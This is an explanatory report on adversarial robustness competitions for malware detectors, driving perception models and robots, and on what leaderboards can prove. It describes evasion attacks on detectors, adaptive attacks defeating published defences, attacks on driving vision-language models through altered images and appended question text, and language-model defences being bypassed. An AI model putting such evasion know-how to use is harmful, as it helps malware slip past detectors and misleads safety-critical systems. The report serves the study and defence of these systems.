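# Adversarial robustness competitions for malware detection, autonomous driving and robotics

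## What these competitions test and how they differ

A robustness competition is a public contest in which organisers set the data, rules and scoring method, and outside teams submit machine-learning systems, attacks on such systems, or both. It measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when someone tries to fool it or when conditions change around it, whereas an ordinary machine-learning contest measures accuracy on data similar to the model's training data. Research groups and companies have held robustness competitions since at least 2017, at first using photographs and later testing malware detectors, the camera software of self-driving cars, and robots.

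Malware detection, autonomous driving and robotics are quite different fields, but they share a practical problem. People rely on these systems where mistakes have serious consequences, yet laboratory tests are usually designed as if future inputs will resemble past ones. Inputs can differ because malware authors deliberately change them, or because of ordinary conditions such as fog.

### Evasion attacks and threat models

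In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. A common kind of Android malware detector reads an app's files without running the app and records a long list of yes/no facts, such as whether the app requests a certain permission, calls a certain system function or contains a certain network address. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes a 2025 contest from the winning team's side, in which the list had 1,461,078 entries. An attacker who changes a few dozen of them without altering the harmful code may change the verdict from "malicious" to "benign".

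*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) is about vision-language models for driving, which answer questions about a traffic scene from camera images. In one test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car followed its route normally until the researchers altered its camera images, and then it veered towards a gas station.

A claim that a system is robust needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the options for attacks on image classifiers. An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. This distinction hardly matters for malware, where the attacker wants the classifier to answer "benign". An attacker with white-box access can read the whole model, while one with black-box access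 can only submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker with neither must build the attack against another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called a transfer attack. That hope is often reasonable, though Kurakin and colleagues report that the share of altered images that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. Defences that look strong against attackers who don't know about them often fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. One example is filters that clean up an image before classification.

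The last part of a threat model is what the attacker may change, which is usually limited by a budget. The Android contest represents each app as a list of zeros and ones and lets the attacker change at most k entries. This rule is written ‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ k, where x is the original list and x′ is the altered one. The organisers set k at 25, 50 and 100.

### Feature space and problem space

Editing the list is easier than editing the app. The list belongs to the feature space, the numbers a model computes from an input, while the app file belongs to the problem space. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues point out that a list that evades the detector may not correspond to any working app, so success in feature space shows a weakness in the model but not that anyone could exploit it. The Android contest therefore has a separate track in which the attack must modify real app files and keep them working.

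Attacks on camera-based systems divide in a similar way. In a digital attack, as Kurakin and colleagues call it, the attacker sets the exact pixel values that reach the model. In a physical attack, the attacker can only place something in front of the camera, and the resulting pixels depend on the angle, distance and light. The CARLA example above is a digital attack, while a sticker on a road sign would be a physical one and much harder to get right.

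### Counting errors

Detector contests use two rates. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of malicious items it flags and FN is the number it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false alarms and TN is the number of harmless items it lets through.

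Either rate alone can mislead, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. In a 2019 contest on Windows malware, the organisers adjusted the target models until they caught every malicious file in the competition. As a result, the deep-learning models among them also flagged more than half of harmless files, according to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*. Later organisers capped false alarms. The Android contest admits only detectors with a false positive rate of at most 1%, which allows 50 mistakes on its 5,000 harmless test apps. Detectors in the 2020 Windows contest needed a false positive rate under 1%, and had to miss less than 10% of malware and answer within five seconds, according to researchers from UFPR, a Brazilian university, who entered the contest (UFPR, 2020).

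An evasion rate is the share of attack samples that get past a detector, and it depends on which samples are counted. Every detector misses some malware that nobody has disguised. These ordinary misses count as evasions if the rate is calculated over all malware, but not if it covers only malware that the detector caught before the attack. The Android contest reports detection over all 1,250 malicious test apps, so its figures under attack include the ordinary misses.

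### Changes that nobody chose

A corruption is degradation of sensor data that no attacker has chosen, such as fog, blur or a lost camera. Fog occurs regardless of a model's weaknesses, so average performance over many foggy images is a sensible summary, provided the images represent the fog that the system will meet. An attacker searches for those weaknesses, so average performance is a poor guide to the damage to expect from an attack.

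Two other kinds of change involve no attacker. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as an object that a driving model trained on ordinary city streets has no category for. Drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, who organised the Android contest, list drift and small deliberate manipulations as the two known weaknesses of learned malware detectors, and they test both.

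### The 2017 contest on photographs

The format developed in a contest that Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised for the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2017. When the inventor of a defence also picks the attacks that test it, readers cannot tell whether a good result reflects a strong defence or weak attacks. The organisers wanted to avoid this problem. Kurakin and colleagues argued that independent teams competing for a prize imitate real security better than self-testing does, though the results are weaker evidence than a mathematical proof.

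Teams submitted three kinds of program: attacks that altered images so that an unknown classifier would give any wrong label, attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong label, and classifiers meant to resist attack. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 images that no contestant had seen, and trimmed the results so that no colour value moved by more than a set limit, between 4 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then ran every defence on every altered image. A defence earned a point for each correct label, and an attack earned a point for each error it caused.

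The final round had 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong label, 65 meant to cause a chosen label, and 107 defences. One team, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Its defence passed each image through a network trained to remove the alterations. Its attack targeted several models at once, on the theory that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

TSAIL's defence correctly labelled 95.3% of the altered images on average across all attacks, but only 11.8% in its worst case, against the single most effective attack. The organisers calculated the worst-case figures only afterwards, and they did not affect the ranking. The defence with the best worst-case figure, 53.6%, placed 24th. A real attacker needs only one method that works, so the leaderboard order was close to useless for choosing a defence.

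Kurakin helped organise a successor on images, the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018). The competitions moved to malware in August 2019, at the hacker conference DEF CON. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) presents the follow-up partly as a way to draw researchers who had practised on images into malware research, which the company considered a more complex problem with a more realistic threat model.

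### ELSA and its platform

Several of the recent contests come from the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded research network that started in September 2022 with 26 founding members. Its coordinator works at CISPA, a German centre for information security. CISPA's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025) reports that the European Commission extended the project by a year, to 31 August 2026.

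ELSA's public benchmark platform lets outside teams download data, submit methods and compare results. It opened in June 2023. It hosted 11 competitions between March 2024 and August 2025, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. According to ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?*, the platform covers six use cases, each led by an academic and an industrial partner. Three are relevant to this report, namely malware detection, robust driving perception, and robots that learn from people. The other three cover medical and genomic data, deepfakes, and questions about confidential documents.

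"Robustness" means something different in each of the three competitions. The malware contest tests detectors against attackers and drift. For driving, ELSA's research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), lists physical and digital attacks among the dangers. Its four test criteria, however, are natural disturbances such as sun glare, unfamiliar cities or cameras, unknown objects, and a model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty, none of which involves an attacker. The robotics contest, described in KTH-RPL's *ELSA Robotics Benchmark*, is even further from security. Teams train a controller for a robot arm by federated learning, in which several sites improve one shared model without pooling their data. The controller is then tested in a simulator on new tasks and in altered surroundings.

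### Four designs

Deployed robustness is how well a complete system in real use withstands attacks and changed conditions. ELSA acknowledges in its agenda that researchers usually test the security of an AI component in isolation from the rest of the system. Contests mostly do the same, and what they leave out depends on their design.

In a fixed attack, the organisers write one attack program and run it on every entry. In the feature-space track of the 2025 Android contest, the program can query each detector without limit and adjust its changes based on the outputs, but it uses the same method on every entry, so the comparison is fair and repeatable. The drift track has no attack program. It tests detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 on four later batches, up to 2022. In deployment, criminals can choose another method or exceed the contest's budget of 100 changes, but vendors can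 also retrain their detectors as new malware arrives.

Live attackers study a target and adapt when an attack fails. The NIPS contest fits this description loosely, since its attackers were rival teams but each had to submit a finished program. The Windows contests fit better. CUJO AI (2020), a partner in the later rounds, recounts that contestants in 2019 had to get 50 malicious files past three detectors without changing the files' behaviour, and that they could inspect the models. In 2020 the targets included detectors built by other contestants, and attackers had black-box access, seeing only each detector's verdict. Microsoft announced that the organisers would run the final files in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to check that they still worked, and would count queries towards the ranking. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) added a track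 on phishing detectors.

Commercial antivirus products have more layers of defense than the targets in these competitions had. Elastic called the 2019 models "naked" because they lacked even lists of known good and known bad files. But the 2020 contestants had six weeks, while a criminal group can keep working on an attack for as long as it is profitable.

The newest live contest, described in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), concerns driving. Its 54 teams altered camera images, and could also append text to the questions, to make driving vision-language models answer wrongly. The teams knew one model, and the second phase added another that was hidden from them. The contest involved no moving car, whereas in deployment a vehicle would brake or steer based on the answers, subject to any other sensors and checks it had.

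In competitions that use fixed degraded data, every team gets the same degraded images and there is no attacker. The main example is BRAVO, described by Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. Its task is semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The test images include real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and clean scenes to which the organisers added raindrops, lens flare or strange objects. One track allows training on a single dataset of city scenes, and the other allows a longer list of datasets. A deployed car's actions change what it senses next, so misreading one frame can put it in a worse position for the next. Still images cannot test this effect, which requires a closed-loop test.

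Trials on real hardware come closest to real-world use, but they are rare and expensive. In the Robot Air Hockey Challenge at NeurIPS 2023, teams wrote programs for a robot arm that plays air hockey against another arm. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster et al., 2024) reports that the top three teams got to play on the real table, where all three did considerably worse than in simulation. The organisers had to add a safety layer and tune the programs by hand, so they counted only the simulated rounds. A deployed arm would also have to work without engineers standing by, despite months of wear, and in many settings with people within reach.

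The table lists the main contests by date. It classes the air hockey challenge as real hardware because its last stage ran on physical robots, although the ranking came from simulation.

| Year | Domain | Design | Who attacks | What teams submit | What earns the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Photographs (NIPS) | Live attackers, through finished programs | Rival teams | Attack programs or classifiers | Errors caused, or correct labels under attack | Kurakin and colleagues |
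| 2019 | Windows malware | Live attackers | Contestants with white-box access | Altered versions of 50 malicious files | Evasion of three detectors with behaviour intact | CUJO AI |
| 2020 | Windows malware | Live attackers | Contestants with black-box access | Detectors, then altered files | For attackers, evasion rate and number of queries | Microsoft |
| 2021 | Windows malware and phishing | Live attackers | Contestants | Altered files and phishing samples | Efficient evasion of the detectors | Microsoft |
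| 2023 | Robot air hockey | Real hardware (last stage only) | Nobody; the simulator adds noise and disturbances | Control programs | Success in simulated tasks and games, within safety classes | Liu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Driving images (BRAVO) | Fixed degraded data | Nobody | A label and a confidence value for each pixel | Accuracy, reliability of confidence, detection of unknown objects | Vu and colleagues |
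| 2025 | Android malware | Fixed attack, plus a drift track | The organisers' program | Detectors | Detection rate after up to 100 changes; for drift, accuracy across four periods | Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues |
| 2026 | Driving vision-language models | Live attackers | Contestants, against one known and one hidden model | Altered camera images and text added to questions | Wrongness of the answers, less penalties for image change and added text | Zhang and colleagues |

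## What a leaderboard can and cannot prove

Suppose a contest ranks two malware detectors by the share of malicious apps they still catch after the organisers' program has altered the apps. Detector A catches 78% and detector B catches 70%, so A comes first. Someone choosing between them can't conclude from these scores alone that A is harder to fool, that its lead is more than luck, or that its alarms are usually right. With the size of the test set and a few other rates, they could check the last two by arithmetic, but finding out whether A is really harder to fool is much more difficult.

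### An upper bound on robustness

A detector's robustness under a given threat model is its detection rate against the best attack that the threat model allows. If D(f, a) is the share of malware that detector f catches under attack a, then

R(f) = the minimum of D(f, a) over all allowed attacks a.

The organisers' program is only one of the allowed attacks, so R(f) cannot be higher than the score under that program. A score of 78% means that A's robustness is at most 78%. It could be as low as 5% if nobody has yet tried the attack that works. B's robustness is at most 70%, but these two upper limits don't show which detector is more robust. If a second attack cuts A to 20% and B to 60%, the ranking reverses, even though the organisers measured the original scores correctly.

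Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on a detector's robustness, provided the organisers combine the results properly. Suppose they run two attacks against A on 1,250 malicious apps. One gets 275 apps past the detector and the other gets 300, so the detection rates are 78% and 76%. If the two attacks succeed on entirely different apps, an attacker who can try both gets 575 through, and A catches only 54%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend this method, which counts an item as safe only if it survives every attack. They also point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

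Defenders can sometimes prove robustness mathematically, which gives a lower bound on it instead of an upper one. The guarantees are modest so far. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a common method that adds random noise to the input typically guarantees correct answers only for changes even smaller than imperceptible ones, and needs a lot of computation.

### How a defence can stall an attack

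Most automated attacks on neural networks follow gradients. The attack program calculates how a small change in each input number would affect the model's error, moves the input in the direction that increases the error most, and repeats this many times. If a detector's designer adds a step that rounds the inputs, tiny changes usually disappear, so the calculated gradient is zero and the program has no direction to follow. The inputs that fool the model all still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can work around it or use a search method that needs no gradient.

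Athalye and colleagues named this effect "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits that the inventors had set. One of the defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and said it was computationally impossible for an attack to cover more of the random variations. Athalye and colleagues did so by averaging over random samples of the variations, which reduced accuracy to zero.

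Some malware detectors get a similar advantage by reading only a limited part of each file. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows detectors, notes that this can cut off everything an attack has added. The detectors' good scores then depend on where the attack put its changes.

A reader can sometimes spot a stalled attack in the published results. Giving the attacker a larger budget of changes should never help the defender. An attacker who can read the model should do at least as well as one who cannot, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. When results break one of these rules, the attack is probably at fault. Passing the checks is weaker evidence that the attack worked properly, because Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual list of five symptoms does not cover every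 case.

A better safeguard is an adaptive attack on the finished defence. By 2020 researchers ran some version of this test on nearly every new defence they proposed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them with well-known techniques. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it to their own. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, which is a serious problem for any contest that runs one program against every entry.

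### Re-tests since 2025

Researchers are still overturning published results. The example closest to the malware contests is *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025), which re-tested Android detectors whose inputs are lists of zeros and ones. The strongest, PAD-SMA, had earlier kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 attacks with no limit on the number of changes, so fewer than 16.55% of attempts had succeeded. Such attacks usually calculate fractional changes and then round them to zero or one, which loses much of their effect. A new attack designed for zeros and ones succeeded against PAD-SMA 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit.

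The original figure was a warning sign, because an attack with no limits should nearly always succeed. However, malware has to keep working, which limits the entries an attacker can change. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi had full knowledge of the models and worked only in feature space, not with real apps.

Estimates of how well one family of image defences works have fallen repeatedly. These defences "purify" an image by adding random noise and then removing it in many small steps with a generative model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. Calculating an exact gradient through all the steps takes so much memory that earlier testers used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, saved memory by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them all. They measured one defence's accuracy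 under attack at 42.75%, compared with the 70.64% its inventors had reported. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two other re-tests of purification, which gave accuracies of about 46.84% and 16.8%. The lower figure is not directly comparable with the others because that test also controlled the defence's randomness, which makes the attack easier.

Strong attacks can also take a lot of computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a purification defence did about as much damage as random noise, and a successful attack on this type of defence took two days on two data-centre GPUs. A contest organiser with dozens of entries may be unable to run such an attack on each one. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), some public leaderboards avoided the problem by excluding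 defences that are hard to test, including those that use randomness.

The problem extends to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Similar defences may also fail together. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an attack against one purification defence and used it unchanged on others. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with very small changes to the images. So if the top ten entries on a leaderboard all use variants of one method, their good scores are not independent evidence that the method is robust.

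Some defences do hold up. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the figures claimed for the other two of the nine defences they examined. Both used adversarial training, which means training the model on altered examples. Adversarial training remains one of the few approaches to survive adaptive testing, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists its drawbacks, including lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and little protection against types of change not used in training.

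Contest organisers could make their upper bounds tighter by choosing better attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that ranks attack programs under equal conditions, because many robustness tests rely on unverified code and uneven computing budgets. Automation may also help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that language models working on their own could break 13% to 21% of a set of real published defences, although Tramèr and colleagues had written in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. AI systems have improved a great deal since the 2025 study, so those percentages are best treated as a lower bound for current systems.

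### Why the same detector can be useful or useless

Suppose now that detector A's 78% holds up, and that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps. How often its alarms are right depends on how common malware is among the apps it scans, which is called the base rate. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

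The table applies this to 100,000 apps.

| | 10% of apps are malware | 0.1% of apps are malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps | 10,000 | 100 |
| Malicious apps flagged | 7,800 | 78 |
| Harmless apps | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 90% | about 7% |

Both columns describe the same detector. An analyst at a company where one app in ten is malicious could act on nearly every alarm, but if only one in a thousand were malicious, the analyst would spend most of the day on harmless apps. Malware makes up one-fifth of the 2025 Android contest's test set, and at that proportion 95% of A's alarms would be correct.

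A better detection rate barely helps in the second column. Catching all 100 malicious apps would raise the share of correct alarms from 7% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor in its performance. Contests that cap false positives at 1% and rank entries by detection rate reward improvement in the less important number, at least where malware is rare.

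Such low false positive rates are also hard to measure. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would flag an average of five in 5,000 harmless apps, but it could easily flag two or nine by chance.

### When two ranks cannot be told apart

A score from a limited test set would differ slightly on another set of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this fluctuation, and for a detection rate p measured on n malicious samples it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A rate of 20% on 1,250 samples has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The true rate is within two standard errors of the measured rate about 95% of the time, which in this example gives a range of roughly 18% to 22%.

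Let detector C catch 20% of these samples under attack, and detector D 22%. If each had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, and D's lead of 2 points could easily be luck. But contests run all entries on the same samples, and some apps are simply harder to catch than others, for every detector. The right comparison therefore looks only at the apps on which C and D disagree. D's lead amounts to 25 apps, which could come about in very different ways:

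- D catches 30 apps that C misses, and C catches 5 that D misses. The standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so D is almost certainly better on samples of this kind.
- D catches 225 apps that C misses, and C catches 200 that D misses. The standard error is about 1.7 points, and nobody can say which is better.

A reader generally cannot tell two ranks apart when the gap between their average scores is less than about two standard errors of the paired difference, which compares the two entries on the same samples. Calculating this standard error requires the results for each sample. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) points out that a bare list of averages is misleading because it makes every gap look meaningful.

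The threshold for significance has to be stricter when there are many entries, because with enough comparisons some gaps will look significant by chance. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that tests every pair of entries, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, and then counts how many rivals are clearly better or clearly worse than each entry. If two of an entry's nine rivals are clearly better and three are clearly worse, it could rank anywhere from third to seventh.

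Many of the top entries on a leaderboard can be statistically indistinguishable. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied corrected paired tests to the top ten submissions in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Even with 8,400 test items, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) sensibly treats the top of its leaderboard as a band of indistinguishable systems.

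A larger sample does not compensate for a weak attack. With a million samples, the standard error of a 20% score would shrink to 0.04 percentage points, but the score would still be only an upper bound on robustness.

### Repeated submissions to one test set

The standard error also assumes that nobody chose the detector because of its score on this test set. In most contests, teams submit many versions and keep the best. If a team submits 20 equally good versions of detector C, and their errors are unrelated, the highest score will on average be about 2 points above the true rate. In practice, versions of one detector make mostly the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller. Choosing a version by its test score is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of particular data and does worse on new data.

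As a precaution, Kaggle usually splits the test set. Teams see scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part determines the final ranking. Blum and Hardt wanted the public scores to be reliable too, and proposed a rule called the Ladder. If a team's new submission improves on its best published error by more than a set margin, the organisers publish the new error, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise they show the old best again, so the team learns nothing from tiny gains, which are mostly noise.

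Blum and Hardt's mathematical results concern the worst case, a team that deliberately games the leaderboard. With k submissions and n test items, such a team can create an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows like √(k/n). Under the Ladder, the error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten and raises the second by about 13%. In a simulation, Blum and Hardt combined random guesses that happened to score well. The ordinary public leaderboard showed a strong result for a submission that was no better than coin-flipping on new data, while the Ladder's score was only slightly off. One weakness of the Ladder, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), is that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one contestant controls.

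Ordinary contestants seem to do much less damage. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality contest under the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

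Most of the exceptions had an identifiable cause. One contest had only 400 public and 100 private test items. Another used brain recordings from seven people and did not split them randomly between the public and private sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that such differences between data sets may be a more pressing problem than repeated submissions. They also note that when many entries have nearly equal scores, ranks can change greatly between the public and private leaderboards without any overfitting.

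Small test sets still call for caution. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes one entry in a medical imaging contest that computed its public score from 103 images. Changes that raised the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private data too, but smaller gains did not carry over.

The Kaggle evidence is reassuring only about overfitting to the samples. In a robustness contest with a fixed attack, teams can also adapt to the attack program. A private set of new apps would not reveal this if the organisers altered them with the same program. Athalye and colleagues found an example among the 2018 defences. A classifier that re-encoded its input kept 80% accuracy under the attack its inventors had trained it against. Its accuracy fell to 30% under a better attack, compared with roughly 50% for a model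 trained against a stronger attack without the encoding.

### Scoring rules as targets, and small fields

Contestants optimise for whatever earns points, which was average rather than worst-case accuracy in the 2017 contest on photographs. A cap on false positives, as in the Android contest, gives teams a reason to keep their false positive rate just under the limit, since a detector that flags more apps also catches more malware. A driving contest that deducts points for visible changes encourages contestants to make subtle ones, whether or not a real attacker would care about subtlety.

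The choice between two reasonable measures can reverse a ranking. Suppose detector E catches 900 malicious apps before an attack and loses 300 of them, while detector F catches 1,100 and loses 400. E looks more robust by attack success rate, because the attack succeeds on 33% of the apps it had caught, compared with 36% for F. But F still catches 700 apps after the attack, and E only 600. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) makes the success rates comparable by attacking only malware that every detector caught beforehand, although this leaves out the samples that the weakest detector missed.

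Anderson-Cook (2019), in *How to Host a Data Competition*, warns that without careful planning, the winning entries overfit the supplied data and so do not solve the host's actual problem. She recommends comparing entries across types of scenario after the contest. That would help with robustness too, because an average score can combine near-perfect results on one malware family with failure on another.

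It is also hard to tell why a winner won. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), written by the organisers of three early contests, says that a contest is not a controlled experiment. The winning team may have had a better method, more computing power or more time, and a handful of entrants is too few to separate these explanations. To credit the method, someone has to train the same detector with and without it.

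In contests with live attackers, a small field also makes the upper bound looser. Suppose one capable team in 20 would find a given weakness in detector A, and teams work independently. The chance that nobody finds it is 77% with five teams and about 5% with 60, though it is higher if teams copy one another's methods.

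## A fixed automated attack: the 2025 Android malware competition

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition took place in spring 2025 as part of SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Four researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy organised it. Teams could enter any of its three tracks, which covered edits to the feature lists, edits to the app files, and drift.

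ELSA's rules allow only machine-learning detectors that read an app's files without running the app, and forbid lists of known malware. Teams download the test apps and the attack program, run the attack on their own detector and upload the detector's verdicts. They must also supply their code so that the organisers can repeat the test, which makes cheating difficult. Because teams ran the test themselves, they had the attack program and the test apps while they were still building their detectors. The contest had no hidden test of how detectors perform against an unfamiliar attack.

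### The apps and their labels

The apps come from AndroZoo, a research collection of more than 20 million Android apps. The training set has 75,000 apps, 25,000 from each year from 2017 to 2019, with nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The two attack tracks use 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious test apps from January 2020 to June 2022, so even without an attack, every detector is tested on apps newer than any it was trained on.

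The organisers labelled each app using its report from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least ten did, and left out the rest. This excludes apps with doubtful labels, but probably also some of the malware that is hardest to detect. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 2022 malware from another collection. Raising the threshold for "malicious" from two engines to four reduced the share of malware that the detectors missed from 63.8% to 46.9%. The contest's threshold of ten is much stricter, so its detection rates are probably higher than the same detectors would achieve on malware that only a few engines recognise.

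### DREBIN features and SecSVM

Every submission in the feature track uses DREBIN features, a format that researchers introduced in 2014 along with a detector of the same name. Four of the eight kinds of features come from what an app declares in its manifest file: hardware such as the camera, the permissions it requests, components such as screens and background services, and the system messages it responds to. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted system functions, the permissions the code actually uses, calls that DREBIN's inventors considered suspicious, and network addresses. Each distinct item in the training apps becomes one entry in a list, set to 1 if an app contains the item and 0 if it doesn't. Even a web address that appears in only one app gets its own entry, which helps explain why the list has 1,461,078 entries. For any one app, almost all of them are 0.

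The DREBIN detector gives each entry a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app has:

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here xᵢ is 1 if the app has feature i and 0 if not, b is a constant, and d is the number of entries. The app counts as malicious if s is above zero. The weights come from a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes.

A sum like this is easy to manipulate. Suppose a malicious app scores 3, and the detector has learned a weight of −1 for each of several features typical of harmless apps. Adding three of these features lowers the score to 0, and the app passes with its harmful code intact. SecSVM, the contest's other baseline, limits the size of the weights so that the score depends on many features rather than mostly on a few. If no weight can be lower than −0.05, the same app needs at least 60 additions. This is an improvement,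 but an attacker allowed 100 changes can still make that many.

Both detectors do badly against an attacker who knows their weights. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) attacked versions of both that used only the 10,000 most useful features, on a different set of apps. The attacks always succeeded, and on average they had to change one feature to get past DREBIN and about six to get past SecSVM.

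### The two attack programs

Both attack programs are genetic algorithms, which search by trial and error in a way loosely modelled on evolution. As Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe, each candidate solution in the feature track is a list of features to add or remove. The program starts with candidates drawn from the features of harmless apps, applies each to the malicious app and gets the detector's malware score. It keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, mixes parts of them and replaces some parts at random. It repeats this until the detector classifies the app as benign or a fixed number of rounds has passed. For some kinds of feature, the program can only make additions, because removals could break a real app.

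The threat model in ELSA's rules is an attacker who knows the features and the model itself, but this program uses only the model's output scores. A program that used more of that knowledge could be more effective within the same rules.

In the app-file track, the attacker knows neither the model nor its features. The attack searches for a set of changes to the file, such as adding a permission or disguising the name of a component. Before the search starts, a tool tries every possible change on a copy of the app and discards those that cause errors when it rebuilds the file. The search is slow because the program has to build a new app for each candidate set and run the whole detector on it. ELSA's rules describe the limit on changes in terms of the amount of injected data, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe it as 100 modified features.

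An app that builds without errors may still not work. Scano and colleagues ran altered apps on a phone and compared their behaviour with that of the originals. Of 50 apps altered by AdvDroidZero, an earlier research attack, only 28 still behaved as before. Scano and colleagues did not check the contest's own attack this way. If it also breaks apps, some evasions in this track involve malware that could no longer do harm, and the detectors' scores are somewhat too low.

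### Results against the attacks

The figures below come from the winning team's paper, because Sotgiu and colleagues list no results on the competition's page and do not seem to have published a report elsewhere. Besides DeepTrust and the two baselines, the table includes SVM-CB, which limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time, and C-PCT, a neural network trained on apps in date order with a method meant to preserve its earlier correct answers. The percentages are shares of the 1,250 malicious apps.

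| Detector | False alarms (of 5,000) | Caught, no attack | Caught, 25 feature changes | Caught, 50 feature changes | Caught, 100 feature changes | Caught, app-file attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% (unofficial) |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 41 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
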